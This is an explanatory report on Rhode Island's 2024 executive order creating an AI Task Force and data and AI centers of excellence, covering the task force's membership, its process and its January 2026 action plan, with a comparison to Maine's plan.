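# Rhode Island's AI Task Force and the 2024 Executive Order That Created It

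## What the executive order says

On 29 February 2024, Rhode Island Governor Dan McKee signed Executive Order 24-06, "Artificial Intelligence and Data Centers of Excellence", at Rhode Island College in Providence. The order created an advisory AI Task Force, two "centers of excellence" inside state government (one for data and one for AI) and the post of chief data officer. McKee chose Jim Langevin, a former congressman, to chair the task force. The order's text, on the Rhode Island Governor's Office website, contains fourteen recitals explaining the reasons for it and seven numbered paragraphs of instructions, which took effect immediately.

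An executive order is a governor's instruction to the executive branch, the departments and agencies that answer to the governor. It is not a statute and does not bind private firms. Binding them requires a law from the General Assembly, the state legislature, where several AI bills were pending when McKee signed the order. News From The States, in *Rhode Island now has its own AI task force and data center*, described one that would have allowed civil suits over "algorithmic discrimination", for instance when an institution uses AI to automate decisions about jobs or financial aid. Two companion bills dealt with undisclosed AI-generated media in the 90 days before an election, which an executive order also could not have regulated.

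A 2008 case gives some idea of how far a governor's order can reach private companies. Governor Donald Carcieri had ordered the state's Department of Administration to make every business with a state contract use E-Verify, a federal database for checking whether employees may legally work. In *Rhode Island Coalition Against Domestic Violence v. Carcieri*, the Rhode Island Superior Court was not persuaded that Carcieri had exceeded his powers, because the director of administration, a member of his cabinet, already had broad statutory authority over state purchasing. But the court thought the department had likely skirted the state's rule-making law, and told it to issue a proper rule, with notice and public comment. The ruling was preliminary and based on a thin record, but it suggests that a governor can reach the state's suppliers through a department that has its own powers, and that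 even then the order alone may not be enough. McKee's order places no conditions on companies, whether or not they sell to the state.

### Why an AI order is mostly about data

Most of the order concerns data. Neither the first eight recitals nor the first two operative paragraphs mention AI. Paragraphs 3 and 5, which are among the longest, mention it only in their last item.

McKee gives his reason for this in the eleventh recital: "efficient, ethical and unbiased AI adoption" depends on a data program that is well governed, secure and standardized. The idea is that an AI system will reproduce any faults in the state records it uses, such as two agencies recording the same family differently or a file leaving out a group of people. Another recital concerns protecting data from unauthorized access by people or by AI algorithms. In the governor's release, *Governor McKee Signs Executive Order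 Establishing Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024), Jonathan Womer, then director of administration, said that better data would also help the government judge where AI could do the most good.

The argument is reasonable, and it is strongest for a system that uses state records to predict or decide something, such as which benefit claims need a second look. It is much weaker when an employee asks a commercial chatbot to tidy up a letter.

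The data half of the order builds on a 2023 law. According to Results for America (2023), a nonprofit that promotes the use of evidence in government, McKee signed the *Rhode Island Longitudinal Data System Act*, which concerns the state's education and workforce data, in June 2023. The act gave a new governing board until 1 November 2023 to send the governor and both chambers a plan for a statewide integrated data system. The order's recitals say the board issued its Rhode Island Data Governance Program Plan on that date, and paragraph 1 of the order begins "Pursuant to" that plan.

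The legislature had listed nine things for the board to consider, including a state chief data officer, "data federation", privacy and security, and access to data for researchers and state analysts. McKee's order, issued four months later, covers all four. AI was not on the list. Much of the order therefore seems to be the next step in a data project that was already under way, with an AI program added. Two other items on the list, sustainable funding and a timeline, have no counterpart in the order.

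### The seven paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of the order concerns a single governance structure for data. Rhode Island already had two systems that linked records from different agencies. The Rhode Island Longitudinal Data System (RILDS), in the Office of the Postsecondary Commissioner, tracks people from early schooling through college and into work. The Ecosystem, as the state calls it, belongs to the Executive Office of Health and Human Services and links health and social-service records, starting from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. According to Results for America, the state had used the Ecosystem for projects on opioid use disorder and on preventing child maltreatment.

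McKee told the Department of Administration and the two systems to create a single governance structure and a "federated data platform", in which the records do not all move into one database under one owner. The *Rhode Island Integrated Data System Act* (2025) later described the arrangement as one in which programs keep control of their data but can share it securely for an approved project. Under McKee's order, each agency also keeps ownership of its data and must approve any sharing. The order also calls for public dashboards, plain-language summaries and wider access for outside researchers.

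Much of this is now statute. In June 2025, the Rhode Island General Assembly amended the 2023 law to put both systems under one board. It also copied three of paragraph 1's aims almost word for word, those on public access, state analysts and outside researchers.

**Paragraph 2**, a single sentence, says that people who analyze data for the state count as "agents of the state programs they support", as far as the relevant agreements allow. This probably matters a good deal in practice because federal law restricts who may see student records (under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act) and health records (under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act). An analyst who counts as part of the program can receive a file as an insider, while giving the same file to an outsider might be an unlawful disclosure. McKee did not explain this reasoning, but the legislature more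 or less did in 2025, when it made the two data systems agents of the agencies that share data with them and added that such sharing "does not constitute a disclosure or release". McKee may have limited the provision to what the agreements allow because a governor cannot waive federal privacy law.

The chief data officer works in Enterprise Technology Strategy and Services (ETSS), the central technology division of the Department of Administration. The director of administration appoints the officer, who reports to the state's chief information officer, at the time Brian Tardiff. The officer's first task is to build and run the Data Center of Excellence, an office that develops strategies and recommendations on how agencies collect, check, use and share data, and on getting the state ready for AI. Government Technology's headline, *Rhode Island Creates AI Task Force, Data Centers*, could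 be misread as referring to buildings that house servers.

Paragraph 4 also requires the chief data officer to set up an AI Center of Excellence, with the department's support. The center is meant to promote AI policy and procedures and improve state operations. McKee assigned it to produce a state code of ethics for AI, meant to minimize bias and guide state employees, and a risk analysis that includes safeguards and predictions about where the technology is going. The center must consult the Institute for Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies at Rhode Island College, and other experts as needed. ETSS has since planned to run data and AI from one combined center, which it describes on its page *Data, Analytics and Artificial Intelligence*.

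Paragraph 5 requires every state agency to take part in the federated system, identify its most valuable datasets for policy analysis, share data, and look for places where AI could securely and transparently improve its work. If a law or written agreement prohibits sharing, the agency must notify the chief data officer in writing. If the law or agreement only restricts sharing, the agency must help work out a procedure, such as redacting or anonymizing the records, that lets internal researchers use the relevant parts.

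Agencies must participate only "to the extent practical" and share data only as far as is "practical and permissible under law". Paragraph 1 also gives each agency the final say over its own data. The order states no penalty for an agency that could legally share its data but chooses not to.

Paragraph 6 of the order gives the task force only two duties: to weigh the dangers and benefits of AI as its use spreads, and to advise "state policy makers". The governor appoints the chair and members, who come from the public and private sectors and serve at the governor's pleasure. The task force must follow the Open Meetings Act, the state law on public access to meetings of public bodies.

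The mandate is brief and broad. It covers AI in general, not just AI in government, and "state policy makers" presumably includes legislators as well as the governor. It gives the task force no power to decide or carry out anything. Early accounts were slightly unclear about this. The governor's release said the administration hoped that all the new bodies together would make government more efficient, improve services and support the technology in the private sector. StateScoop, in *Rhode Island governor creates AI task force, data chief role*, reported those hopes as the charge of the task force alone.

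In paragraph 7, McKee told the Department of Labor and Training, the Department of Education and the Office of the Postsecondary Commissioner to develop AI training together. The training is to cover state workers, employees of towns, quasi-public agencies and public colleges, and private-sector workers. The agencies are to train private-sector workers through Real Jobs Rhode Island, a state job-training program that began in 2015. This offer of training is the order's most direct contact with private business. The agencies must also find ways to add AI to existing training programs and college curriculums.

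### Who writes the code of ethics?

The task force advises, while the centers act within the executive branch. But people close to the order disagreed about who was responsible for the code of ethics.

Paragraph 4 assigns the code to the AI Center of Excellence. The governor's release does too, and it quotes Tardiff calling the code "our first order of business". But *RIC Prof. Tim Henry Joins Former Congressman Langevin*, a Rhode Island College announcement, says the task force would create the code and produce a comprehensive report "by next summer", though the order assigns it neither task. News From The States reported that the AI center and the college's institute would write the code together.

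Langevin chairs the task force and also leads the institute that the AI center must consult. He was therefore likely to have some say in a code of ethics whichever body wrote it, either as a consultant to the center or as head of the task force, which is an advisory panel.

The signed text takes precedence on who had the duty, and it assigns the duty to the center. The center belongs to the department that runs the state's technology, so a code written there can become working policy for state employees. The same code from the task force would be a recommendation, which the department could adopt, rewrite or ignore. Private employers could ignore the code in either case. The task force could still offer a draft or write a report, and it published a report in January 2026. The college's summer date was a goal, not a legal deadline. Langevin also distinguished between the two bodies when the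 report was released. Ocean State Media's *Rhode Island releases its roadmap for AI* reports that he described the AI center as a state initiative based in ETSS.

### What the order leaves out

The order does not require the task force to write a report, and it sets no deadline for the task force, the centers or the agencies. It provides no budget and has no end date. It also does not define AI or instruct agencies to list the AI systems they already use. A bill from Representative John Lombardi, then before the legislature, would have required an inventory of the agencies using AI.

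Other governors had been setting up similar bodies for about six months, usually on stricter terms. Of the six states compared here, only Rhode Island did not ask its task force for anything in writing. In Oklahoma, Governor Kevin Stitt's *Executive Order 2023-24* (2023) required a report by 31 December 2023 and ended the task force on the same date. New Jersey's *Executive Order No. 346*, from October 2023, allowed twelve months for a report. Alabama's *Executive Order No. 738* (2024) set a deadline of 30 November 2024, dissolved the task force once it reported, and required an inventory of generative AI from every executive agency. Massachusetts acted two weeks before Rhode Island, and its order, archived as AGORA's *Massachusetts EO 629 (AI Strategic Task Force)* (2024), lapses 30 days after its task force reports. AGORA's *Wisconsin Executive Order #211* (2023) set no deadline but required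 an "advisory action plan".

The order has no end date, so it and the task force will pass to McKee's successor. McKee lost the Democratic primary in September 2026 (CBS News, *Incumbent Rhode Island governor projected to lose Democratic primary*, 2026), and Helena Foulkes, a former CVS executive, won the general election (Donnis, *After winning big, Foulkes turns her attention to governing Rhode Island*, 2026). Her inauguration is on 5 January 2027 (News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM, *Governor-Elect Announces Additional Members Of Transition Committee*, 2026). The task force's members will then serve at her pleasure, and she could keep them, replace them or rescind the order. Rescission would leave in place the data provisions that the General Assembly enacted in 2025, but it would remove the task force's only legal basis, which is paragraph 6 of the order.

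## Who served on the task force and how it worked

McKee had named Langevin chair by 4 March 2024, four days after signing the order, according to NewsRadio RI's *State Task Force To Deal With Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The task force first met on 15 July, after what Providence Business News described as months of planning meetings.

Langevin graduated from Rhode Island College in 1990 and now leads its Institute for Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies as distinguished chair. McKee also created the institute, according to *Governor McKee, Rhode Island AI Task Force Invite Public Input* (Rhode Island Governor's Office, 2025).

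The vice chair, Chris Parisi, is president of Trailblaze Marketing, a Providence firm, and founded the Rhode Island Small Business Coalition. He came to the task force as an advocate of AI, though he expected it to destroy some jobs. He had already rebuilt his agency around the technology and had lobbied the McKee administration for more than a year to set up the task force. He told Providence Business News that Langevin's national stature and experience of legislating on new technology gave the effort credibility. Parisi also hosts a podcast, *AI Wave*, where he later discussed the task force's work.

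### The 24 seats

MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, published the full list of members in July 2024. The list below groups them by the type of institution they came from.

| Kind of member | Seats | Who held them |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies | 9 | The heads of administration, labor, commerce, health and human services, emergency management, business regulation, schools and postsecondary education, plus chief digital officer Brian Tardiff |
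| Employers | 6 | Executives or representatives of Citizens Bank, the insurer Amica, General Dynamics Electric Boat, the manufacturer Taco Comfort, the health system Care New England and Parisi's marketing firm |
| Higher education | 2 | Langevin; Francis Doyle III, provost of Brown University |
| Legislature | 2 | Senator Lou DiPalma; Representative Jacquelyn Baginski |
| Workforce and community groups | 2 | Nina Pande of Skills for RI; Oscar Mejias of the Rhode Island Hispanic Chamber of Commerce |
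| Municipal government | 1 | Charles Lombardi, mayor of North Providence |
| Organized labor | 1 | Michael Sabitoni |
| Students | 1 | Addison Heffernan of Bishop Hendricken, a high school |

State officials were the largest group, and some of them were in effect advising themselves. Jonathan Womer, the director of administration, ran the department that houses both centers of excellence, and the chief data officer who was to run the centers would report to Tardiff. Because these officials would have to carry out much of the advice, they could object early to anything unworkable. Having them as members also made the task force a less independent check on their work.

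Employers held six seats and organized labor held one. No civil liberties, privacy or consumer group had a named seat, and no company whose main business is developing AI had one either. The Governor's Office later said, however, that the members included tech industry leaders.

The order charged the task force with assessing both risks and opportunities. People who lose a job or a benefit because of a faulty algorithm see different risks than a bank or a state agency does, and the two legislators probably came closest to representing such people. Baginski had sponsored the algorithmic discrimination bill. DiPalma, an engineer who did graduate work on AI in the 1980s, told Providence Business News that he would concentrate on finding and putting in place "guardrails". Advocacy groups could still attend a public meeting or answer a public survey, but that is much less than helping to write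 the recommendations.

### Twenty-four members or seventy?

Published counts of the membership vary widely. What's Up Newp (2024), a local news site, printed the same 24 names as MeriTalk. Rhode Island College also counted 24 members, but said they were business leaders and an eight-member academic team led by Tim Henry, the professor who directs the college's AI program.

The college's description does not match the governor's list. Henry is not on the list, and only four of the 24 people on it worked in education, including the two state education commissioners, so it cannot include eight academics. In *Rhode Island releases its roadmap for AI*, the nonprofit news site Rhode Island Current instead described Henry's group as a "sub-unit" of academic leaders from across the state. If all eight came from outside the governor's list, there were 32 people in total.

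The University of Rhode Island's *URI professors aiding state’s push to become national leader in artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the largest figure, crediting the final report to "about 70 task force members". Two of them were URI professors: Gaurav Khanna, a physicist who oversees the university's research computing, and Zhu (Drew) Zhang, who holds a chair in AI and business analytics. Neither was among the 24, but both worked on fact-finding teams, so the university presumably counted everyone on the six teams, which would average about a dozen people each.

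Under paragraph 6 of the order, only the governor's appointees are members. Unless McKee appointed more people after July 2024, the task force had 24 members, and the other 45 or so people helped with its work. This suggests that most of the people who worked on its report were not members.

### The first meeting

The task force first met at 3 p.m. on Monday, 15 July 2024, at the Department of Administration in Providence. According to MeriTalk, the agenda consisted of opening remarks from McKee, Langevin and Parisi, as well as introductions and an open discussion. Most members attended, but DiPalma, who was traveling out of state, and Angélica Infante-Green, the education commissioner, were absent.

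According to Rhode Island Current (2024), Langevin announced that fact-finding teams would spend the next year on topics such as finance, government, education and small business, after which the task force would produce a report and a road map for using AI. The order had not asked for either. McKee said he would fold the report into his plan to raise Rhode Islanders' personal income by 2030, which gave it an economic purpose that the order had not mentioned.

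Several members said their organizations already used AI or soon would. Edmund Shallcross III, Amica's chief executive, said the company had used machine learning for years and expected to use AI in nearly every part of its business within one to five years. Marc Pappas, who directed the state's emergency management agency, said AI helped with mapping, judging damage from images and deciding where to send resources after a disaster. Elizabeth Kelleher Dwyer, the director of business regulation, pointed out that her department had already issued nine pages of guidance on AI to insurers that March.

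Others were more worried. Liz Tanner, the commerce secretary, said many businesses were "very nervous about AI". Christopher Horvath of Citizens Bank warned that "bad actors" could exploit the technology, and Tardiff said the state could not deploy it effectively without data security. Parisi wanted state uses of AI to be "ethical and unbiased". He also said, "I'm not here to say AI will not take your jobs".

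Because the Open Meetings Act applied, reporters could attend the task force's meetings and use its official documents. Providence Business News reported from the minutes that the full task force would next meet in the fall and that the fact-finding teams would start well before then.

### Hiring Accenture

McKee's order came without a budget, and most members had other full-time jobs, so the state looked for an outside firm to do some of the organizing.

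On 25 June 2024, the state issued a request for information, a notice that asks companies what they could offer without committing the state to anything. More than a dozen replied, including Amazon Web Services and Google. On 17 July, two days after the first meeting, the state opened a request for proposals, inviting companies to bid by 14 August for the role of "advisory partner". The request for information did not close until 24 July, so the state spent a week inviting bids before it had finished collecting information.

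Accenture, a consulting and information technology company based in Dublin, won the contract. Providence Business News reported that the state would pay it no more than $74,980, out of a federal grant. Olivia DaRocha, a spokesperson for McKee, said Accenture would coordinate the delivery of the final report, help run meetings, and advise on best practices worldwide for adopting AI and reducing its risks. Parisi declined to comment on the contract and referred questions to Tardiff, who did not respond.

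DaRocha's description does not make clear who would write the report, since "coordinate the delivery" could mean anything from keeping a calendar to drafting most of the text. Accenture's role matters because it sells technology services and benefits commercially when its clients adopt more technology. But its fee was small for a project that would run well into the following year, and probably too small to pay for much original research in six sectors, which was the teams' responsibility.

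### The fact-finding teams

According to Rhode Island Current, the task force divided into six teams in December 2024, five months after Langevin announced the idea. This was later than the July minutes had indicated. One team covered both manufacturing and defense, and the others covered government, education, health care, finance, and small businesses. The University of Rhode Island's list adds startups and nonprofits to the small-business team and maritime technology to the defense team.

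Most of what is known about how the teams worked comes from people who took part. Khanna was on the health care team and Zhang was on the manufacturing and defense team. They told the University of Rhode Island that each team looked at how its sector already used AI and what people in the sector feared from it, then discussed how the state or employers might respond. Khanna's team, for example, weighed possible gains in diagnosis against concerns about privacy and patients' trust before proposing any action. Zhang's team heard from people in manufacturing and defense who worried that automation would displace workers, and discussed how those workers could retrain.

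Organizing the work by sector made sense because a hospital and a shipyard use AI for different things, and people inside each industry know where it would help. But some problems do not belong to any one sector. Police surveillance might have come under government, and biased hiring software could have come up in all six teams or in none. DiPalma had wanted the task force to look across the areas as comprehensively as possible, and the final report draws common themes from the six reviews. Still, a problem no team had investigated would have been hard to add at that stage.

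### Asking the public

On 25 April 2025 McKee and the task force announced an online survey of Rhode Islanders, open until 9 May. The state had evidently moved the deadline, since Rhode Island ETSS's *State of Rhode Island AI Task Force Public Input Survey* gave the end of April as the closing date.

The two offices also described its purpose differently. ETSS told residents that their answers would help shape recommendations for "regulations and frameworks" on responsible, safe and equitable use. The Governor's Office emphasized innovation and efficiency in its announcement, though Langevin also used the announcement to ask people to share their concerns.

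The survey asked how AI had changed respondents' jobs in the past two years, what they thought its biggest opportunities were for the state, and whether they believed AI should be regulated. According to Rhode Island Current's *Task Force Wants to Hear From Rhode Islanders About AI*, a final section asked whether Rhode Island should try to position itself as a leader in AI. A survey open to anyone, as this one was, can turn up complaints and ideas that a panel of executives would miss, but it cannot measure what Rhode Islanders as a whole think, because people with strong views on AI or a professional interest in it are more likely to answer.

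Coverage of the final report does not give the number of survey respondents or a breakdown of their answers. The closest it comes to a result is Henry's remark, reported by Rhode Island Current, that all industries had seemed receptive in the task force's conversations and surveys. The remark does not indicate how many residents wanted regulation.

In an interview for Ocean State Media's *How Rhode Island plans to harness the power of artificial intelligence*, Langevin said that over 70% of employers would rather hire someone with AI skills and no experience than someone with long experience and no AI skills. He attributed the figure to "surveying employers" but did not say who conducted the survey or how many employers answered. The figure seems to come from a different survey than the public one, which was for residents in general.

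The task force also held a public forum on Wednesday, 28 May 2025, nearly three weeks after the survey closed. *The Future of AI in RI*, published by the task force, advertised it as a "fireside chat" with a panel discussion and an interactive part. It was scheduled from 11:30 a.m. to 2 p.m. at CIC Providence, a shared office building. Those hours would have suited people who work downtown better than shift workers.

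In June, Parisi's podcast released a recording of a live event at which he, Langevin and Henry explained the task force's goals and took questions on balancing AI's risks and opportunities. The event may well have been the May forum, but AI Wave's *Inside RI's AI Task Force* (2025) does not give its date.

### From summer 2025 to January 2026

By then the report was almost due. Rhode Island College had promised it by that summer, and Providence Business News had reported a target of mid-2025.

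On 7 August 2025 Parisi's podcast, AI Wave, released *Inside the AI Task Force Report & Global Policy with Kelly Rogers* (2025), a conversation with Rogers, a chief of staff at Accenture, about the report and its main recommendations. The episode's description refers to recommendations that "will be offered to the Governor", so the task force had settled on at least some of its advice by then but had not yet delivered it.

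The finished action plan is dated 26 January 2026, and the task force released it two days later at Rhode Island College. The release came about seven months after the mid-2025 target and eighteen months after the first meeting, though the order had set no deadline. Rhode Island Current's account of the release includes no reason for the delay.

It is unclear whether the task force still has work to do. The University of Rhode Island's *Rhode Island’s AI Task Force Report* says the group "has completed its work". But Langevin said at the release that people should not treat the plan as "a one-and-done", and the order has no end date.

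## What the action plan recommends

The action plan defines AI as the ability of machines to make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions normally done by people", Ocean State Media reported when the task force released the plan. This definition covers the fraud detection software that banks used long before ChatGPT, but it fits programs that generate text or images less well. Because the plan is advisory, the definition has no legal effect.

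The task force wants Rhode Island to be a national leader in applied AI by 2030, according to Mudambi in the Providence Business News article *R.I. unveils strategy to create a statewide AI-proficient workforce*. "Applied" presumably means using AI in hospitals, factories and offices rather than building the underlying models.

The plan calls Rhode Island's colleges and research institutions "key differentiators". Tim Henry, the Rhode Island College professor who led the academic group, told Ocean State Media that the state is small and its institutions already work together, so it could train its whole workforce quickly. A company deciding where to open an office would then find people there who could use AI. But a map in the plan shows 38 states with AI task forces or similar bodies, and many of them presumably hope to attract the same companies.

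### Two lists of four

The proposals that apply to every sector fall under four themes: educating and retraining the workforce, government leadership, frameworks for using AI, and "collaboration and scale". Mudambi lists four "components": education and workforce, cross-sector collaboration, defense industries and maritime technology, and life sciences. The first two match themes in the plan and the last two are industries. The list omits government leadership and frameworks for using AI.

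Mudambi was probably describing another part of the action plan. The State of Rhode Island's *Strengthening Cybersecurity and Modernizing Technology Infrastructure*, a page on the governor's 2030 plan, says the action plan contains recommendations for each sector, cross-sector priorities and "unique opportunities to lead". Defense, ocean technology and life sciences look like such opportunities, since a coastal state with a submarine builder could plausibly claim an advantage in at least the first two.

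### Training and the 70% figure

Training workers is the plan's top priority. It calls for schools and colleges to have curriculums focused on AI, from kindergarten up, by 2030. For people already working, the task force proposes AI accreditation, micro-credentials (short qualifications in a particular skill) and registered apprenticeships, which combine paid work with training. A trade-press summary, Mary Scott Nabers' *Rhode Island adopts statewide AI action plan to address rising demands*, also lists mentoring, incentives for training and efforts to raise public awareness of AI.

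The best evidence of demand for workers comes from finance. Henry said financial firms had been "probably the most vocal" about needing them, and that a shortage of people who could implement AI safely and securely was holding the firms back.

Langevin preferred to cite the statistic that over 70% of employers favor AI skills over experience. He told Ocean State Media that "we found" this, which suggests the task force did the research, but the survey it announced in 2025 was of residents rather than employers. He may have been repeating a national poll.

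The number deserves little weight. "AI skills" could mean anything from writing a decent prompt to building a model, and what employers say about two imaginary candidates is weak evidence of whom they hire. The case for training does not depend on the number. Langevin's comparison was with an employee who refused to use computers or the internet. One can accept that such a person would struggle without believing that a little AI knowledge is worth more than years of experience.

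### AI in state government

Under the second theme, the state would try out AI in its own operations. Chatbots or virtual assistants could handle some requests from residents. Gaurav Khanna, the physicist on the health care team, told the University of Rhode Island that chatbots could help people find information about government programs and benefits. Langevin suggested having AI fill in parts of a form when somebody calls.

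The task force also wants residents to see AI at work in the state's physical services, for example on public transit buses, and it proposes an "AI-driven policy management system". Accounts of the plan do not explain what AI would do for the buses or what the policy system would manage. The chatbot proposal is much clearer, and probably easier to test, because the state could check a sample of answers against its program rules.

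Langevin said government should set an example for private companies by using unbiased data and algorithms. Ocean State Media reported that some people, whom it did not name, fear this would lead to more surveillance.

There is a current example of what they might have in mind, although it is separate from the plan. Dozens of Rhode Island municipalities host Flock cameras, which read license plates automatically. *Rhode Island has new rules for Flock cameras* (Wright, 2026) reported in October that the McKee administration's statewide standards for such cameras were voluntary for now.

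The plan's main reported safeguard for government AI is a requirement to monitor its decisions for bias and disparities. Monitoring could expose a system that treats one group worse than another, but it would do little about a system that watches everyone equally. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Testimony on 26-H 7119, An Act Relating to State Affairs and Government* (2026) asked more broadly for "stringent transparency and vetting requirements" for AI in government.

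### A guidance body and shared computing

The third theme calls for a "centralized AI guidance body". Henry described an advisory group drawn from universities, industry and government. Mudambi describes a "Center of Excellence for AI and Data within state government" that would evaluate risks such as job displacement, loss of privacy and algorithmic bias, and recommend rules. It is not clear whether the task force wants an outside advisory group, a state office, or both.

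It is also odd to recommend the state office in 2026, because McKee had ordered the creation of both centers almost two years earlier. The recommendation amounts to finishing that work, which was still under way. Two days after the plan's release, Tardiff (2026) wrote in *2025 Division of Enterprise Technology Strategy and Services Annual Report* that officials were evaluating bids from vendors to help create a combined center.

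In a newer proposal, the task force suggests that the state "build or designate a secure, shared data and compute environment for approved AI projects". A hospital and a university, for example, could then analyze sensitive records together on protected machines without each buying its own or emailing files. Whoever approves the projects would have a good deal of power over who uses the data and for what, so the membership of the guidance body matters more than it first appears.

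A related proposal is for secure "technology stacks", the layers of hardware and software on which AI systems run. Henry called security "one of the most critical factors of all of this". He said the task force had no preference among AI models, or between proprietary and open-source ones, and he expected it to settle on "a core set of tools" that each industry could build on.

### AI-RI

The best-known proposal under the fourth theme is AI-RI ("AI for Rhode Island"), a hub with a physical site and a website. Businesses could use it to try trusted AI tools and, as Langevin described it, experiment with models using their own data. Mudambi reports that the plan also calls for shared "sandboxes", controlled settings where organizations can test AI before relying on it.

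The hub would also offer technical advice, project management help and learning materials, and it would develop projects that benefit the state. It would probably do the most good for small manufacturers and charities, which often can't pay for all of this themselves as a large bank can. Indrani Mandal, who teaches computer science at the University of Rhode Island, saw a chance for students to gain experience by helping small businesses.

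According to Ocean State Media, the task force hoped that AI-RI would also reduce "red tape" in government uses of AI. That could conflict with the plan's safeguards, because red tape can include both duplicated paperwork and the reviews that catch faulty systems before they affect the public.

The rest of this theme concerns partnerships across industries and across New England, along with grants to speed up research and adoption.

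### The six sectors

**Health care** has the fullest published findings. Khanna's team found encouraging results in radiology, where AI had helped detect health problems sooner and with fewer errors. Health care organizations already use AI for claims, transcription and scheduling. The team also saw promise in precision medicine, which tailors treatment to each patient and might reduce drug side effects. Its proposals include "smart hospital" pilots, AI programs for rural and underserved patients, and a statewide network for sharing health data. The network would be the most ambitious proposal and would face the privacy laws that already complicate the state's data work.

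In **finance**, Henry said, companies had used AI for years and were among the best prepared to adopt more of it. The proposals therefore focus more on checking what firms already do than on helping them start. According to Mary Scott Nabers, they include toolkits to help firms comply with the rules, a lab to validate models and test them for bias, and AI systems to detect fraud and cyberattacks. The task force would also require "explainable AI" in customer-facing applications, meaning systems whose results a person can explain. A lender, for example, could then tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

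**Manufacturing** has been slower, in Henry's view. Drew Zhang, who served on the manufacturing and defense team, told the University of Rhode Island that both industries already had a foundation in older kinds of AI, such as data mining and predictive analytics, but that companies found generative AI hard to deploy. The plan recommends demonstration projects, retraining and a possible grant program for AI equipment. It also suggests making more use of defense contracts and federally funded research centers. These are sensible ways to help a firm that cannot afford the equipment or has not seen it work, but they would help less if generative AI is a poor fit for much of the firm's work.

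The **education** proposals include teaching students about AI, encouraging schools to adopt AI tools, developing a framework to govern the tools' content, and using predictive analytics to forecast educational needs. An AI portal would match researchers with funding sources.

The task force proposes supporting small businesses, startups and nonprofits with grants, chatbots built for particular kinds of business, an open library of resources, and subsidized tools from cloud providers and universities.

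Several of the government proposals, including a data governance framework and a data analytics center, closely resemble work the 2024 order had already assigned. A statewide "AI-Cyber response initiative" is newer.

### Risks and remedies

Published accounts of the plan mostly describe its risks and proposals separately. The table pairs them, and some pairings are inferred from what a proposal would do.

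| Risk | Proposals that could reduce it |
|---|---|
| Privacy | A secure shared computing environment; data governance; review by the guidance body |
| Bias | A testing lab for financial models; monitoring of government decisions; explainable AI for customers |
| Job loss | Retraining, credentials and apprenticeships; review by the guidance body |
| Security | Security investments; the AI-Cyber response initiative; AI systems that detect fraud and attacks |
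| Over-reliance and patients' trust | AI and ethics in medical education; ethical standards for health care |
| Regulatory uncertainty | Compliance toolkits; closer alignment with other jurisdictions' rules |

The proposals on bias are the most concrete, since a lab can run a model on test cases and compare the results for different groups. The proposals on job loss are weaker. Retraining helps workers who can move into new roles, but published accounts of the plan include nothing for those who cannot. Much of the plan is also meant to speed up AI adoption, which could cause the job losses that retraining is supposed to soften.

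The action plan does the least to address over-reliance on AI. A medical school course may teach future doctors to question an AI system's diagnosis, but it will not reach practicing doctors or a state employee who approves whatever the software suggests.

### Advice instead of strict rules

At the plan's release, Henry said the task force did not want government to "lay out strict regulations about AI" and preferred to "pull a cross-sector group together that is going to advise". The plan concludes that the rollout should be "industry led, in close collaboration with academic, government, and community partners". Langevin described the aim as "responsible adoption that puts Rhode Islanders first".

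Henry also pointed out that businesses could act on many of the recommendations immediately, without waiting for state money or direction. That is a good argument for a clinic that wants appointment-scheduling software, but a weaker one when a company benefits from a system that harms someone else. A lender whose model wrongly rejects good applicants may eventually notice the lost business, but an applicant who needs the loan cannot wait for that, and the lender is free to ignore the recommendations.

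The task force's stated goals left open whether it should propose regulation. Rhode Island ETSS's *State of Rhode Island AI Task Force* says the group would develop recommendations for "regulations or frameworks" covering bias, privacy and accountability, so frameworks alone would be enough. Unlike Henry, Khanna, who worked on the plan, told the University of Rhode Island that regulation was critical to protect citizens from AI's possible harms.

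The plan calls for more regulation than Henry's remarks suggest. Mudambi reports that it recommends a centralized regulatory framework for state agencies that handle a lot of data, such as those under the Executive Office of Health and Human Services. The proposal on explainable AI goes further, because it would impose a requirement on private financial firms. An advisory group cannot do that, so the requirement would have to come from a regulator with the necessary powers or from the General Assembly. The Assembly has legislated on narrower questions, and McKee signed three laws on specific uses of AI after the 2026 session (News From The States, 2026).

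"Industry led" is also hard to reconcile with the list of proposals. Companies can train their own staff and buy their own software, but someone in government would have to rewrite the public school curriculum, put AI on state buses and open up state records.

The task force recommended that the state "appoint owners for each of the thematic areas" but did not name any. This is a serious gap in a plan with a 2030 target, because nobody in particular is responsible for a theme until it has an owner. Money is a similar problem, because Ocean State Media, Mary Scott Nabers and Mudambi report no costs for the grants, subsidized tools, physical hub or shared computing. The only deadline they give for a recommendation is 2030, for the new curriculums.

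### How Maine's plan differs

Maine's task force published its final report in November 2025, about two months before Rhode Island's. Governor Janet Mills had created the task force in December 2024 and required a report by the end of October 2025. The report contains 34 recommendations, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Artificial Intelligence in Maine*, from the governor's office.

Many of the recommendations in a late draft by the Maine AI Task Force (2025) are similar to Rhode Island's. The draft proposed training for workers and teachers, better access to advanced computing, help for small firms and an AI hub built with the state's colleges. Rhode Island's plan covers finance and defense in more detail, while Maine's focuses more on rural health and small towns.

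The larger difference is how the two groups dealt with harm. Mills had explicitly told hers to explore how to protect residents from harmful uses of AI, and the draft devotes one of its six sets of recommendations to that. It calls for near-term legislative and executive action where a harm is apparent and the response clear, and for further study where the right response is uncertain. It also suggests ways to affirm to courts how existing laws apply to AI. The final report recommends exploring protections for consumers, children and creative industries, and more openness about the AI tools state agencies use.

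These are still recommendations, and "exploring protections" is a weak commitment. But Maine's approach gives legislators a way to decide when advice is enough and when to write a law, while Henry's preference for an advisory group does not. Membership may partly explain the difference. Maine's 21 members included John Brautigam, the head of Legal Services for Maine's Elders, whose clients are among the people a faulty or fraudulent AI system could hurt. Rhode Island's task force had no named seat for a comparable group.

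## What the state has done since

Rhode Island has made more visible progress on the data half of Executive Order 24-06 than on the AI half. Since 2024 the state has hired a chief data and analytics officer, begun labeling sensitive files and asked companies to bid on setting up a combined center for data and AI. It does not seem to have published the code of ethics. The action plan is only ten months old, and it is harder to identify anything the state has done because of it.

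### The center and its missing contractor

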